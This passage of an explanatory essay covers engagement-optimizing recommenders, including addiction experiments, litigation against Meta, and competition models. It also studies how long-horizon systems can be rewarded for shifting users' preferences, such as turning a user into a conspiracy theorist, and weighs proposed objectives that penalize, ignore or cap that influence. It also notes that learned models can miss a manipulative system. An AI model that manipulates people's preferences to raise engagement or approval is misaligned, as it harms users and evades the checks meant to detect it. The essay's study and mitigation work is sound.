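The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, so in the model, reducing use by a full hour takes about $2.68 an hour. The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes in their first three weeks. Multiplying $2.68 by 24/60 gives a temptation worth about $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would reduce people's use to what they would have chosen in advance.

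When the model includes habit, temptation increases use later as well as today, because today's use adds to the habit stock. At the estimated strength of habit, this roughly doubles the long-run effect of temptation, from 24 minutes to 48.

The effect of the limits can be used to check that last step. If removing temptation also weakens the habit, the effect should grow over time. I estimate from the published figures that it should have reached about 41 minutes by the last three weeks, but it shrank slightly instead.

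Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension. People may have lost the motivation to keep their limits tight, or habit may respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. Until someone resolves this, the 16% reduction is firmer than the 31% estimate, which is plausible but depends on the model.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment in a June policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, and stress how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

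The brief also lists reasons for caution. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now. The participants were volunteers aged 18 to 64, so the results don't directly cover teenagers, although the effects were similar for participants under 30. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, so simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect. However, reweighting the sample to resemble the US population increases the estimated effect of self-control problems.

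The experiment is good evidence that these apps are habit-forming. But it also didn't vary what any feed showed, so we can't tell from it how much of the habit comes from ranking algorithms and how much from friends' messages, notifications or boredom.

### Good products form habits too

Defenders of retention metrics can accept all this and reply that people also form habits around things that are good for them. Someone who uses a language app every day gets better at the language, which makes the next lesson more rewarding. Allcott and colleagues agree that habit alone doesn't indicate harm, because it can reflect learning or investment. People can also use a product more than they would like and still be much better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, compared with a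 loss of about $20 billion from self-control problems.

Usage data can't show whether a company has formed a habit that helps or harms people. In the model, the habit stock makes further use more appealing, and it can also directly make a person's life better or worse. Only the first effect shows up in usage. Allcott and colleagues could not estimate the second, and they say that after a longer period of reduced use, people might find more peace of mind or miss their friends online.

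The brief suggests a test for individual features. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. It is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more use in future. A platform could ask users each evening whether they want autoplay on the next day, and compare their answers with how much they watch when it is on. Two features could raise retention equally but get opposite results on this test.

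Making people wait before they override a limit would provide further evidence of whether their extra use is impulsive. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied this delay from none to 20 minutes, and some participants couldn't override their limits at all. If most people lose interest after two minutes, the extra use was probably impulsive, but if they still want it after 20, they may have a good reason.

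Both tests could miss a habit that the user has come to endorse. A person who now finds an evening without the app dull may never ask for a limit. Researchers would have to compare what people want before they start, during heavy use and after a long break. By the model's estimates, about 91% of the habit stock disappears after six weeks without use, so the break wouldn't have to last years. If people then chose to return and still endorsed the choice months later, the habit would look more like the runner's.

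Studies in which people took breaks from social media suggest that it does modest harm on average. A four-week break from Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a later five-week study of Facebook or Instagram found an improvement of about 0.05. In the phone experiment, the payments also improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The payments had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

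### *K.G.M. v. Meta*

Courts have begun to consider whether companies are responsible for compulsive use. Thousands of lawsuits allege that social media companies knowingly designed their platforms to addict children. In the first to reach a jury, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the plaintiffs therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps a feed from ending. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

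In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. According to Scientific American, the jury found the companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and failed to warn users about the risks. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube planned to appeal too. Meta maintains that no one app can explain a teenager's mental health, which it calls "profoundly complex".

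Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so this finding doesn't by itself establish that either company set out to create addiction. The verdict also concerned one person and particular features, not the metrics behind them. A plaintiff would need more specific evidence to show that a company knowingly profited from habit in the way the model describes. Internal documents might show, for example, that staff forecast the lifetime value of young users, knew that part of that value came from compulsive use, and kept a feature for that reason.

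Later cases have done less to test the evidence publicly. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases courts had selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial reached jury selection in October, but Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap then did the same.

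### Rules on addictive design

The largest settlement came in August 2026, about a week into a trial in Oakland, California. A coalition of 51 attorneys general alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and had misled the public about the risks. Meta agreed to pay up to $16.7 billion in that case, and up to $18 billion including related claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The settlement ended the trial before a verdict, so the states' allegations remain unproven.

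The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restriction. By default, the apps must also hold back these users' notifications at night and during school hours. Teenagers can choose a feed without personalized ranking. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

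Other governments have targeted design more directly. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to people under 18 without a parent's consent. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues cite a preliminary finding by the European Commission that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A preliminary finding is a step in an investigation and does not settle the case.

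A time limit would cap the minutes that a habit can produce, so a company would gain nothing from making a teenager want more time than the limit allows. But a teenager who opens the app for ten minutes every day still counts as a daily active user, so a company that maximizes daily active users would still gain from the habit. Removing personalized ranking would take away one way to form habits, but notifications and autoplay could still form them. Liability would make companies pay for harm, but it would discourage a harmful habit only if the company expected courts to trace the harm to its design.

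## Do users' freedom to leave and competition between platforms limit manipulation?

Users can often punish a company sooner than a court can, by leaving. The company then loses the revenue they would have brought in later, so a company that looks further ahead has more reason to treat them well.

Suppose a user brings in 1 unit of revenue a month and has a 2% chance of leaving each month. Without discounting, the company can expect 1/0.02 = 50 units from that user in total. If a manipulative feature raised monthly revenue to 1.1 but also raised the chance of leaving to 3%, the expected total would fall to 1.1/0.03, about 37. The company would therefore add the feature if it counted only this month's revenue, but not if it counted all future revenue.

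The argument depends on how many harmed users leave. In this example, the feature increases a user's value unless it raises the monthly chance of leaving above 2.2%. To leave because of a harm, a user has to notice it, blame the platform, have a better alternative and be able to switch easily. Suppose the extra 1% would leave if every user met all four conditions, but only half of users meet each one, independently of the others. Then one user in sixteen meets all four, so the chance of leaving rises to only about 2.06% and the feature increases the user's value to about 53.

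Competition should help by giving users better alternatives. But it also gives each platform a reason to take users' time from its rivals.

### Competing for the same hour

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model this conflict in three steps. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A consumer sees these choices and decides which platforms to join. She then divides her time among them, and each platform earns revenue in proportion to the time it gets. "Addictiveness" here means anything that makes a service less worth joining but makes each extra minute more appealing to someone who has joined. Intrusive notifications and infinite scroll may be examples.

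In their illustration, spending *a* hours on a platform with addictiveness *d* is worth

1 − e^(−(a − d)),

and each hour costs the consumer 0.5, the value of what else she could have done. A higher *d* means she needs more time to get the same value. Solving the model for two amounts of available time gives these results:

| Time available | Number of platforms | Addictiveness | Consumer's net benefit |
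|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Half an hour | 2 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| One hour | 1 | 0.307 | 0 |
| One hour | 2 | 0.163 | 0.072 |

If there were only one platform, the consumer would spend her whole half hour on it even if it weren't addictive, so the platform gains nothing by making its service addictive. Two non-addictive platforms would get 15 minutes each, and her net benefit would be higher, at 0.192. But if one of them raised its addictiveness to 0.05, she would give it 16.5 minutes and its rival 13.5. The rival has the same incentive, and once both have done this, each gets 15 minutes again and her net benefit has fallen to 0.112. Neither goes further, because she would drop a platform that did.

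If the only platform were not addictive, a user with an hour available would leave it after about 42 minutes. The platform therefore makes its service more addictive to fill the rest of the hour, until joining is worth nothing to her. Two competing platforms can't make their services as addictive, because she could drop one and spend her time on the other. In this example, competition helps her only if she has more than about 49 minutes available.

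The half-hour result assumes that a single platform picks the less addictive design when both would earn the same. Ichihashi and Kim show that this assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost money to build. If the cost is high enough, competition makes services more addictive however much time the consumer has. The platforms could then all earn more by agreeing to a cap on addictiveness.

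Competition does align platforms with users under other conditions. If each user could join only one platform, platforms would have to compete to be the one she joins, and she would choose one that isn't addictive. Competition also improves services when the same feature makes them both more valuable and more absorbing, because a platform can then gain more of users' time without sacrificing quality.

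### Time limits and subscriptions

A limit on total use can help the consumer by reducing what platforms gain from addictiveness. If two platforms share her hour and a regulator limits her total use to half an hour, her net benefit rises from 0.072 to 0.112. The platforms still compete for that half hour. Limiting her use of each platform to half an hour instead would end this competition, because neither could take time from the other, and would raise her net benefit to 0.287. Limiting only her own use wouldn't bring this benefit, because platforms don't redesign their services for one person.

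Subscriptions remove the incentive more directly, because platforms that charge a fixed price and earn nothing from users' time choose zero addictiveness. But they also charge for the value they provide. With half an hour available, two subscription services would each charge about 0.049 and leave the consumer with 0.095, slightly less than she gets from two free, addictive ones. A single subscription service would charge her the entire benefit. Ichihashi and Kim prove that free services leave the consumer better off than subscriptions whenever at least two platforms compete for a fixed amount of time that has no other use. An addictive service is better at absorbing the time she would save by dropping its rival, so her threat to drop the rival is stronger.

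All of this assumes that consumers know how addictive each service is before they join. The model fits people who know they can't control their use of an app and so stay away. If people didn't foresee the problem, they would join anyway, and the threat of losing them would no longer restrain the platforms.

### What people do instead

Whether real platforms resemble the half-hour case or the one-hour case depends on where their extra minutes come from. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) measured where the minutes go when people cut back. They worked for Meta in an antitrust case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but Meta did not fund the paper.

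In a 2023 experiment, researchers recruited 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users and offered half of each group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of the app. The payments reduced daily use by about 50 minutes on Facebook and 34 on Instagram, compared with the control groups. People moved 39% of the time they took from Facebook, and 29% of the time they took from Instagram, to activities off the phone (including other devices). The rest went to other apps. Only 6% of the Facebook time went to Instagram and Snapchat, which the FTC considered Facebook's close competitors. Games gained the most time from Facebook, and YouTube gained the most from Instagram.

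If people make the same trade-offs when an app gains time as when it loses time, most of an app's extra minutes come from other apps. That is the situation in which competition encourages addictiveness. But a large minority come from the rest of life, so total phone time isn't fixed. The participants also divided their time among many apps rather than choosing a single platform. Those in the Facebook experiment averaged 70 minutes a day on Facebook, 21 on YouTube, 15 on TikTok and 75 on games.

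For *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) blocked either Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones for one or two weeks. About 400 people took part, mostly from university lab pools. Blocking Instagram increased time on other social apps by 22.7%. Blocking YouTube increased time on social apps by 15.1% but had no detectable effect on time on other entertainment apps. People in the YouTube group also spent more time on newly installed apps, which suggests they had to look for alternatives. The published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025), reports that people also turned substantially to activities away from screens. Usage after the block suggested that inertia had been keeping some people on the apps.

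These experiments show what people do when somebody pays or forces them to change, but not whether they would change because an app had become worse. Advertising comes closer to testing this, because ads make an app worse in a way users can see. Since 2013, Meta has withheld ads from a random group of users. Goodman and colleagues find that a normal quantity of ads reduces use by only 2 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. By their estimates, 10% more ads would reduce time on Facebook by about 0.9% and on Instagram by about 0.4%. The response might be larger if everyone saw more ads, since some people would leave because their friends had. Still, if users respond so weakly to ads that interrupt their feeds, they may respond even less to a harm they don't notice.

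In November 2025, a federal judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta currently held a monopoly. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he found ample evidence that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. Tech Policy Press reports that when TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, Facebook gained the largest share of the time people had spent on it. This is good evidence that the platforms compete for users' time, but such competition can make services more addictive, so the ruling doesn't settle whether competition protects users from manipulation.

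The judge also found it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of a decade ago to today's versions. He may be right, but some people might prefer to have neither version.

### Leaving alone or leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this possibility with more than 1,000 US college students. They define a product market trap as a situation in which people use a product because others do, although they would be better off if nobody used it.

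The researchers first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked the same question but told them that all the other participating students at the university would also be offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or need to be paid, to have every participating student's account deactivated, including their own.

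To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a randomly drawn amount of money would later determine which offers they got, and that they would get an offer only if their answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated could miss an offer worth taking. The group deactivation would go ahead at a university if two-thirds of its students signed up. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report that participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at about 45%.

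The table shows the average values for four weeks, as given by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User deactivates, others keep their accounts | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| User deactivates, others are also offered money to do so | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| Everyone deactivates (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
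| Everyone deactivates (users' and nonusers' answers) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

We can use the TikTok figures to work out the value of being the only person without the app. If a campus with no TikTok is worth zero to the average user, then being on a campus with TikTok and using it is worth −$24. Leaving alone is worth $55 less than that, or −$79. The average user in this sample would be better off if TikTok disappeared, but TikTok could become considerably worse before this user would leave alone.

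Among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2026) describes research on a similar pattern, in which "resistors" dislike a platform but eventually join because the disadvantages of staying away have become too great.

A company can deliberately strengthen the trap by making life without its product worse instead of improving the product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the examples of TikTok hiding comments from people without an account and X blocking them from reading full threads. A far-sighted company would have more reason to do this, because each person it keeps also makes it harder for that person's friends to leave. Splitting a large platform into several smaller ones might not free users, since people could feel obliged to use all of them.

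The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the 2023 version, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Many of those who refused said they feared missing out or didn't want to be without their account while friends kept theirs. If the people who refused valued the platforms more, the averages understate the platforms' value. A shared four-week break may also appeal to people who would want the app back afterwards. This could explain why 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% put a negative value on having the app for four weeks, and 57% said they would prefer a world without it.

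Only 5% of participants wanted a world without map apps, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the results. Some of the researchers have a stake in the findings because they founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective time away from social media.

### Steering the feed

People who can't easily leave may still be able to steer their feed, as the listener in Shirali's example does by refusing a distracting singer's songs to get calm ones. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to the listener and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. Refusing a song costs 8 now and gains 2 at every later step. If the listener's own discount factor is γ, refusing pays when

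2γ/(1 − γ) > 8,

which means γ > 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to exceed 5 steps here. In general, it has to exceed

r_calm/(r_calm − r_singer),

where r is the value of each kind of song. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the listener would have to look more than 10 steps ahead. Steering therefore takes the least foresight when the feed is clearly bad and the most when its recommendations are only slightly worse than what the user wants. A feed could stay slightly worse for years without anyone finding it worthwhile to object.

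This condition applies when listeners who want calm music are too rare to change the algorithm's default choice. A button for showing disinterest would cut the required horizon from 5 steps to 3.9, because the listener could still play some of the singer's songs while telling the algorithm to stop recommending them, and so would give up less at the start. This reduction assumes that pressing the button reduces the listener's payoff by 1 and that the singer's songs, still worth 8, hold the listener's attention two and a half times as long as calm ones.

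A longer horizon on the platform's side can help too. Shirali finds that if enough listeners want calm music, but the rest still pull the algorithm towards the singer, it takes fewer refusals to change what a more far-sighted algorithm recommends. This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how far ahead real users look. It also assumes that users know what they want and that the algorithm has an accurate model of their behavior.

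### Which harms users punish

The freedom to leave works best against obvious low quality, such as clickbait, because users notice it quickly, know which app showed it and have other things to do. Facebook's two-year comparison is consistent with this. A longer optimization horizon helps users in these cases because the company can see the loss when they leave.

The threat of leaving is weaker when users know about a harm but find it hard to escape. A habit makes the first weeks without an app unpleasant, and a social trap makes users worse off if they leave by themselves than if they stay. In the two-system model, even users who can quit completely may get no net benefit from a platform that keeps them just short of quitting. Time limits that apply to everybody, or agreements among friends to leave together, could help such users more than another competitor.

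Being free to leave doesn't protect users from a change they come to endorse. Once the feed has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he values conspiracy theories and would be more likely to leave if it stopped showing them. If the change cut his monthly chance of leaving from 2% to 1.5%, his expected value to the company would rise from 50 to about 67 months of revenue, even if he brought in no more each month. A company that counted only this month's revenue would gain nothing from the change. Competition wouldn't serve the values Bob had before the change either, because a rival would also have to offer him conspiracy theories to win him over.

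## Can a long-horizon objective be designed not to reward changing the user?

Competition gives companies no commercial reason to protect what Bob wanted before the feed changed him, but engineers could try to design the objective to protect it. The system would still plan ahead, but it would receive less reward, or none, for changing him. Most proposals of this kind need an estimate of what a person would have wanted without the system's influence.

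### Penalizing predicted shifts

The four-step forecasting method in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on preference shifts can also be used to penalize a recommender for changing its users.

1. Fit a model to past logs. A neural network reads the lists of items that a user saw and the choices the user made, and estimates the user's current preferences. Nobody can observe these directly, so the researchers assume a rule that links them to choices: the more a user values an item, the more likely they are to pick it. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with this rule, predict the choices in the logs.
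2. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the model predicts a choice, and that choice joins the user's history. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of the user's later preferences.
3. Choose some "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers trust. The researchers use two. In one, the user's initial preferences never change. In the other, they change as they would if the feed chose items at random, which the paper calls "natural" change.
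4. Penalize the difference. The system scores each chosen item by the user's current preferences and also by the two safe alternatives.

The objective for each step is then

v_current + ν₁v_initial + ν₂v_natural,

where each v is the item's value under one set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Suppose a feed could make someone love videos of people quarrelling. The videos would be worth 9 to the changed user, but 1 under both the initial and the natural preferences. Cooking videos are worth 5 under all three. With both weights at 1, the quarrels score 11 and the cooking videos 15, so the system has no reason to create the new taste.

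The researchers tested the objective on simulated users. A recommender could change these users' preferences to make them more predictable, and therefore more engaged. The table gives average total scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
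| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead lowered the sum when the recommenders maximized engagement alone and raised it when they maximized the penalized objective. This result is partly by construction, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum, but it shows that the harm in this simulation came from combining a long horizon with a reward for engagement alone.

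The penalized long-horizon recommender got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalized one and 8% less than the ordinary myopic one, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that tuned ν₁ and ν₂ by their effect on engagement would have a reason to reduce them towards zero.

These figures also assume that the designers know exactly how users change. When the researchers trained the penalized recommender on their learned model of those changes, it did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52. But the learned model overestimated the sum for the harmful, unpenalized long-horizon recommender, giving 8.91 when the true sum was 6.33. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, so it could help a company choose the safer of two, but it would be less reliable for deciding whether either was safe enough.

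The choice of baseline is also a problem, because a random feed can itself change the user. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, even random recommendations slowly drove interests to extremes. The penalty also applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If the videos worth 9, 1 and 1 had been operas, the system would have had just as little reason to introduce the user to them.

### Ignoring the reward from changed preferences

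The penalized objective still gives some credit for engagement from the changed user. If the quarrels became worth more than 13 to that user, they would outscore the cooking videos. Farquhar and colleagues remove this credit completely with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects on reward that don't pass through a "delicate" part of the world. They call a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. To calculate the objective, designers replace the user's actual preferences with those the user would have had if the system had taken some default action.

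In the earlier example, political posts make users angry, which raises the click rate on those posts from 30% to 50%, while apolitical posts get 40% either way. A path-specific system with apolitical posts as its default calculates as if the user will stay calm, so it compares 30% with 40% and shows apolitical posts. If an election then makes the user angry, the system can show political posts, because it didn't cause the anger.

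Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behavior with an agent that wants an ice cream. It can take a long path and earn 1 point, or push a person into a river to clear a short path that earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. It has no incentive to push the person in or to help them out.

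The method has two main weaknesses. First, experiments generally can't measure the quantity it requires beyond a single step. A company can't show someone a month of political posts and also observe how that person would have clicked if the posts had left them unchanged, so it has to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the objective in the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Interests still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

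Designers also have to decide which changes in the user the objective should ignore, and a bad choice can make it favor clickbait again. Clickbait scores worse over a longer horizon because it disappoints the user, and that disappointment is itself a change in the user. In the earlier example, a trusting user scores news 8 and clickbait 10, but a disillusioned one scores clickbait only 1. Ten pieces of clickbait therefore total 10 + 9 × 1 = 19, and ten pieces of news total 80. If the system keeps using the trusting user's scores, the clickbait totals 100 instead. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues find that scoring by either initial or natural preferences leads to constant clickbait in their version of this example.

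A path-specific objective can avoid this if designers treat users' tastes as delicate, meaning the system gets no credit for changing them, but still count changes in trust. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar. They didn't treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they assumed a recommender may fairly earn it through good service. But loyalty can also come from habit, and designers can't tell the two sources apart from usage data alone.

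### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose user can change. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the user evaluates what the system does.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Rewards persuasion, since earlier objections don't count |
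| Initial reward | The user at the start | Locks in initial preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user now, for one step | Allows influence that pays immediately, and gives up planning |
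| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Requires designers to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive to persuade. In Bob's case, it favors showing him conspiracy theories even at a horizon of one step, because it uses the influenced Bob's score of 100 rather than natural Bob's score of −100.

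Initial reward can also fail in the opposite way from lock-in, by changing a user to satisfy preferences that the user no longer has. Derek, the would-be poet, scores encouragement highly at the start. A system that keeps using his initial scores will make him a poet and keep him one, even though, once he is a poet, he rates every step at −10. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition.

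The two remedies from 2022 are closest to natural-shifts reward, although the penalized objective also counts the user's current preferences. They can reduce the reward for manipulation, but they assume that the course a person would have taken anyway is a good standard, and it may be a poor one for someone who is already losing every evening to an app.

### Why unanimous approval permits so little

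Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to allow influence that is clearly good. The system's policy must meet two conditions. First, every version of the user that the system could bring about must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Second, no other policy that meets the first condition may be better for one version of the user without being worse for another.

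The first condition gives each version of the user a veto. Natural Bob rejects any policy that ever shows him conspiracy theories, so the only policy left is inaction. Similarly, tired Diana stops the AI trainer from nudging her to exercise, even if energized Diana would want it to.

Some actions can still win every version's approval. If the trainer could play music that tired Diana scored at 12 and energized Diana at −50, both would prefer it to inaction, which they score at 10 and −100. But agreement becomes harder as the number of versions grows. If each version independently had a 90% chance of approving a policy, two versions would both approve 81% of the time, and twenty would all approve only 12% of the time. Real versions of one person would agree more often than this, but the more ways a system can change people, the more versions have to approve its policy, including some that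 would exist only if the system were manipulative.

The result also depends on the baseline. Many ordinary feeds might pass if "doing nothing" means showing a blank screen, but few might if it means showing a good chronological feed. Carroll and colleagues apply the objective to five examples, and the result is inaction in four of them, counting ordinary news as inaction in the clickbait case. The fifth shows that even unanimous approval can permit questionable influence, because the objective allows a system to make a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water.

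They suggest that if no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a feed that might radicalize people, but less helpful for education or therapy, where changing the person is the purpose.

### Asking people what they want

Surveys avoid having to infer values from clicks, and platforms such as Meta's already use them in ranking. But survey answers reflect the user's standards at the time of the survey. If a system's reward depends on next year's answers, it can increase that reward by making users easier to please by then, just as it could with next year's clicks.

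Asking users in advance what they want removes the reward for changing them, but the platform must then decide when a wish expires. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. Her first request may reflect a considered plan, or she may have since changed her mind for good reasons. A platform could let people commit to a wish for a week or a month and then ask again, much as the phone-use experiment delayed changes to time limits until the next day.

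Most stated wishes are also too broad for a recommender to use directly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people write requests such as "I do not want to see political content after 8pm". A language model judges how well sample items fit sample requests, and a smaller, faster model learns to imitate those judgments. The recommender then adds a term to its usual score:

score = engagement score + w × fit with the request.

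With the faster model, the system can apply a request when it first selects candidates from a huge catalogue, instead of only reordering candidates already selected for engagement.

The researchers tested this with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters and eight minutes using both filters and written requests. Adding written requests raised average ratings on a seven-point scale from 4.4 to 5.4 for control and from 4.9 to 5.7 for satisfaction. The share of recommended films that people had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. People marked 16% of films as interesting, which was not significantly different from the 14% with filters alone. The test was too small and short to establish that written requests don't reduce engagement, and choosing a film is easier than resisting a feed every evening.

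This design requires less knowledge of the user's psychology than modeling preference change does, because users supply the information themselves. But they have to know what they want and take the trouble to write it down. Carroll and colleagues note that people rarely use existing controls, which often don't work well.

The company also decides how much a request counts. In the film study, the weight w was 0.995, so the request almost entirely determined the ranking. Platforms usually set such weights through A/B tests. If they judge those tests by engagement, they will tend to give requests little weight whenever honoring them reduces use. The researchers suggest that users could set the weight instead, which would limit the company's control. But this would not protect a user whose wishes the feed had already changed, since influenced Bob would request more conspiracy theories.

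### Breaks that increase use

Many platforms offer reminders to take a break, but users usually have to set them up. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* proposes a system that learns when to suggest them. Its model is adapted from ecology, where too many predators can exhaust their prey. In the model, frequent use depletes a user's interest and breaks restore it.

Let *p* be the fraction of a user's requests for content that the platform answers with a suggested break. In the model, the user's long-run rate of requests is proportional to

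q(1 − kq), where q = 1/(1 − p).

Here *k* is the natural decay of the user's activity divided by the pull of the recommendations. The request rate is highest when p = 1 − 2k, or when p = 0 (no breaks) if k is 0.5 or more. The platform therefore suggests the most breaks to the people its content attracts most strongly.

For a user with k = 0.25, the best policy answers half of all requests with a break. The request rate then rises from 0.75 to 1.00, in arbitrary units, but the platform serves content for only half of those requests, so the rate at which it serves content falls from 0.75 to 0.50. A company that maximizes visits would gain from these breaks, but one that earns money from each item or advertisement it shows could lose.

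To estimate *k*, the platform must predict how often each person would use it at different break rates, which requires experiments on some of its users. In a simulation based on film ratings, the researchers predicted use with breaks at 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% of requests. The learned policy raised long-run engagement by 5.98% compared with no breaks. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold raised it by 5.74%. However, the researchers chose the best threshold with hindsight, and a slightly lower one reduced engagement.

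Breaks could relieve overuse while serving the company's interest, which makes them easier to adopt than a penalty on engagement. But their timing maximizes future use. Someone with *k* above 0.5 would never get a suggestion to take a break, even if they wanted to spend less time on the app. The objective would still reward any other change in the user that increased visits.

### A cap on total influence

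*Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on the system's influence over the user instead of a penalty for it. Enough extra engagement can outweigh the penalty for any shift in the user, but the system must stay within a limit however much engagement it would gain by exceeding it.

Let Δₜ be the distance at time *t* between the user's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. The system must satisfy two conditions:

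Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step,

where B is the total influence budget and δ is a limit for each step.

The budget limits a sum that counts a lasting change again at every step. If a feed gives someone a permanent taste for jazz that shifts their preferences by 0.05, a budget of 1 will last only about 20 steps. The system would then have to undo the change or stop. The formula for the second condition limits the distance from the baseline, although the paper describes it as a limit on the speed of change. A system could therefore move someone the full distance δ in one step. To limit speed, designers would have to cap the difference between Δₜ and Δₜ₋₁.

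Averages can also hide influence. If a company averaged preferences over all its users, a feed that pushed half of them to the left and half to the right could appear to have no effect. The company would have to measure how far each person's preferences moved and then examine how those distances varied.

Like the penalized objective, a cap requires an estimate of each person's preferences and a forecast of how they would have changed otherwise. In the 2022 simulation, the learned model's estimates were too optimistic for the most manipulative recommender, so a system could exceed a cap based on such a model without being detected. The paper proposing the cap is a formal proposal, with no experiments or recommended values for B or δ.

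The paper does allow the baseline to vary with the system's purpose. For an educational system, the right comparison might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. The paper also proposes a separate rule that a system must not increase people's factual errors. If someone could determine which beliefs were errors, that rule could forbid a system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist while allowing Diana's trainer.

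A company that set its own cap would have an incentive to make it generous and to choose a convenient baseline. If it used its current feed as the baseline, a new version could pass while keeping all the influence the current feed had. An independent auditor could choose stricter terms, but would need access to the platform's logs and the power to run experiments on its feed.

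## What happens when AI assistants are selected for approval and return visits?

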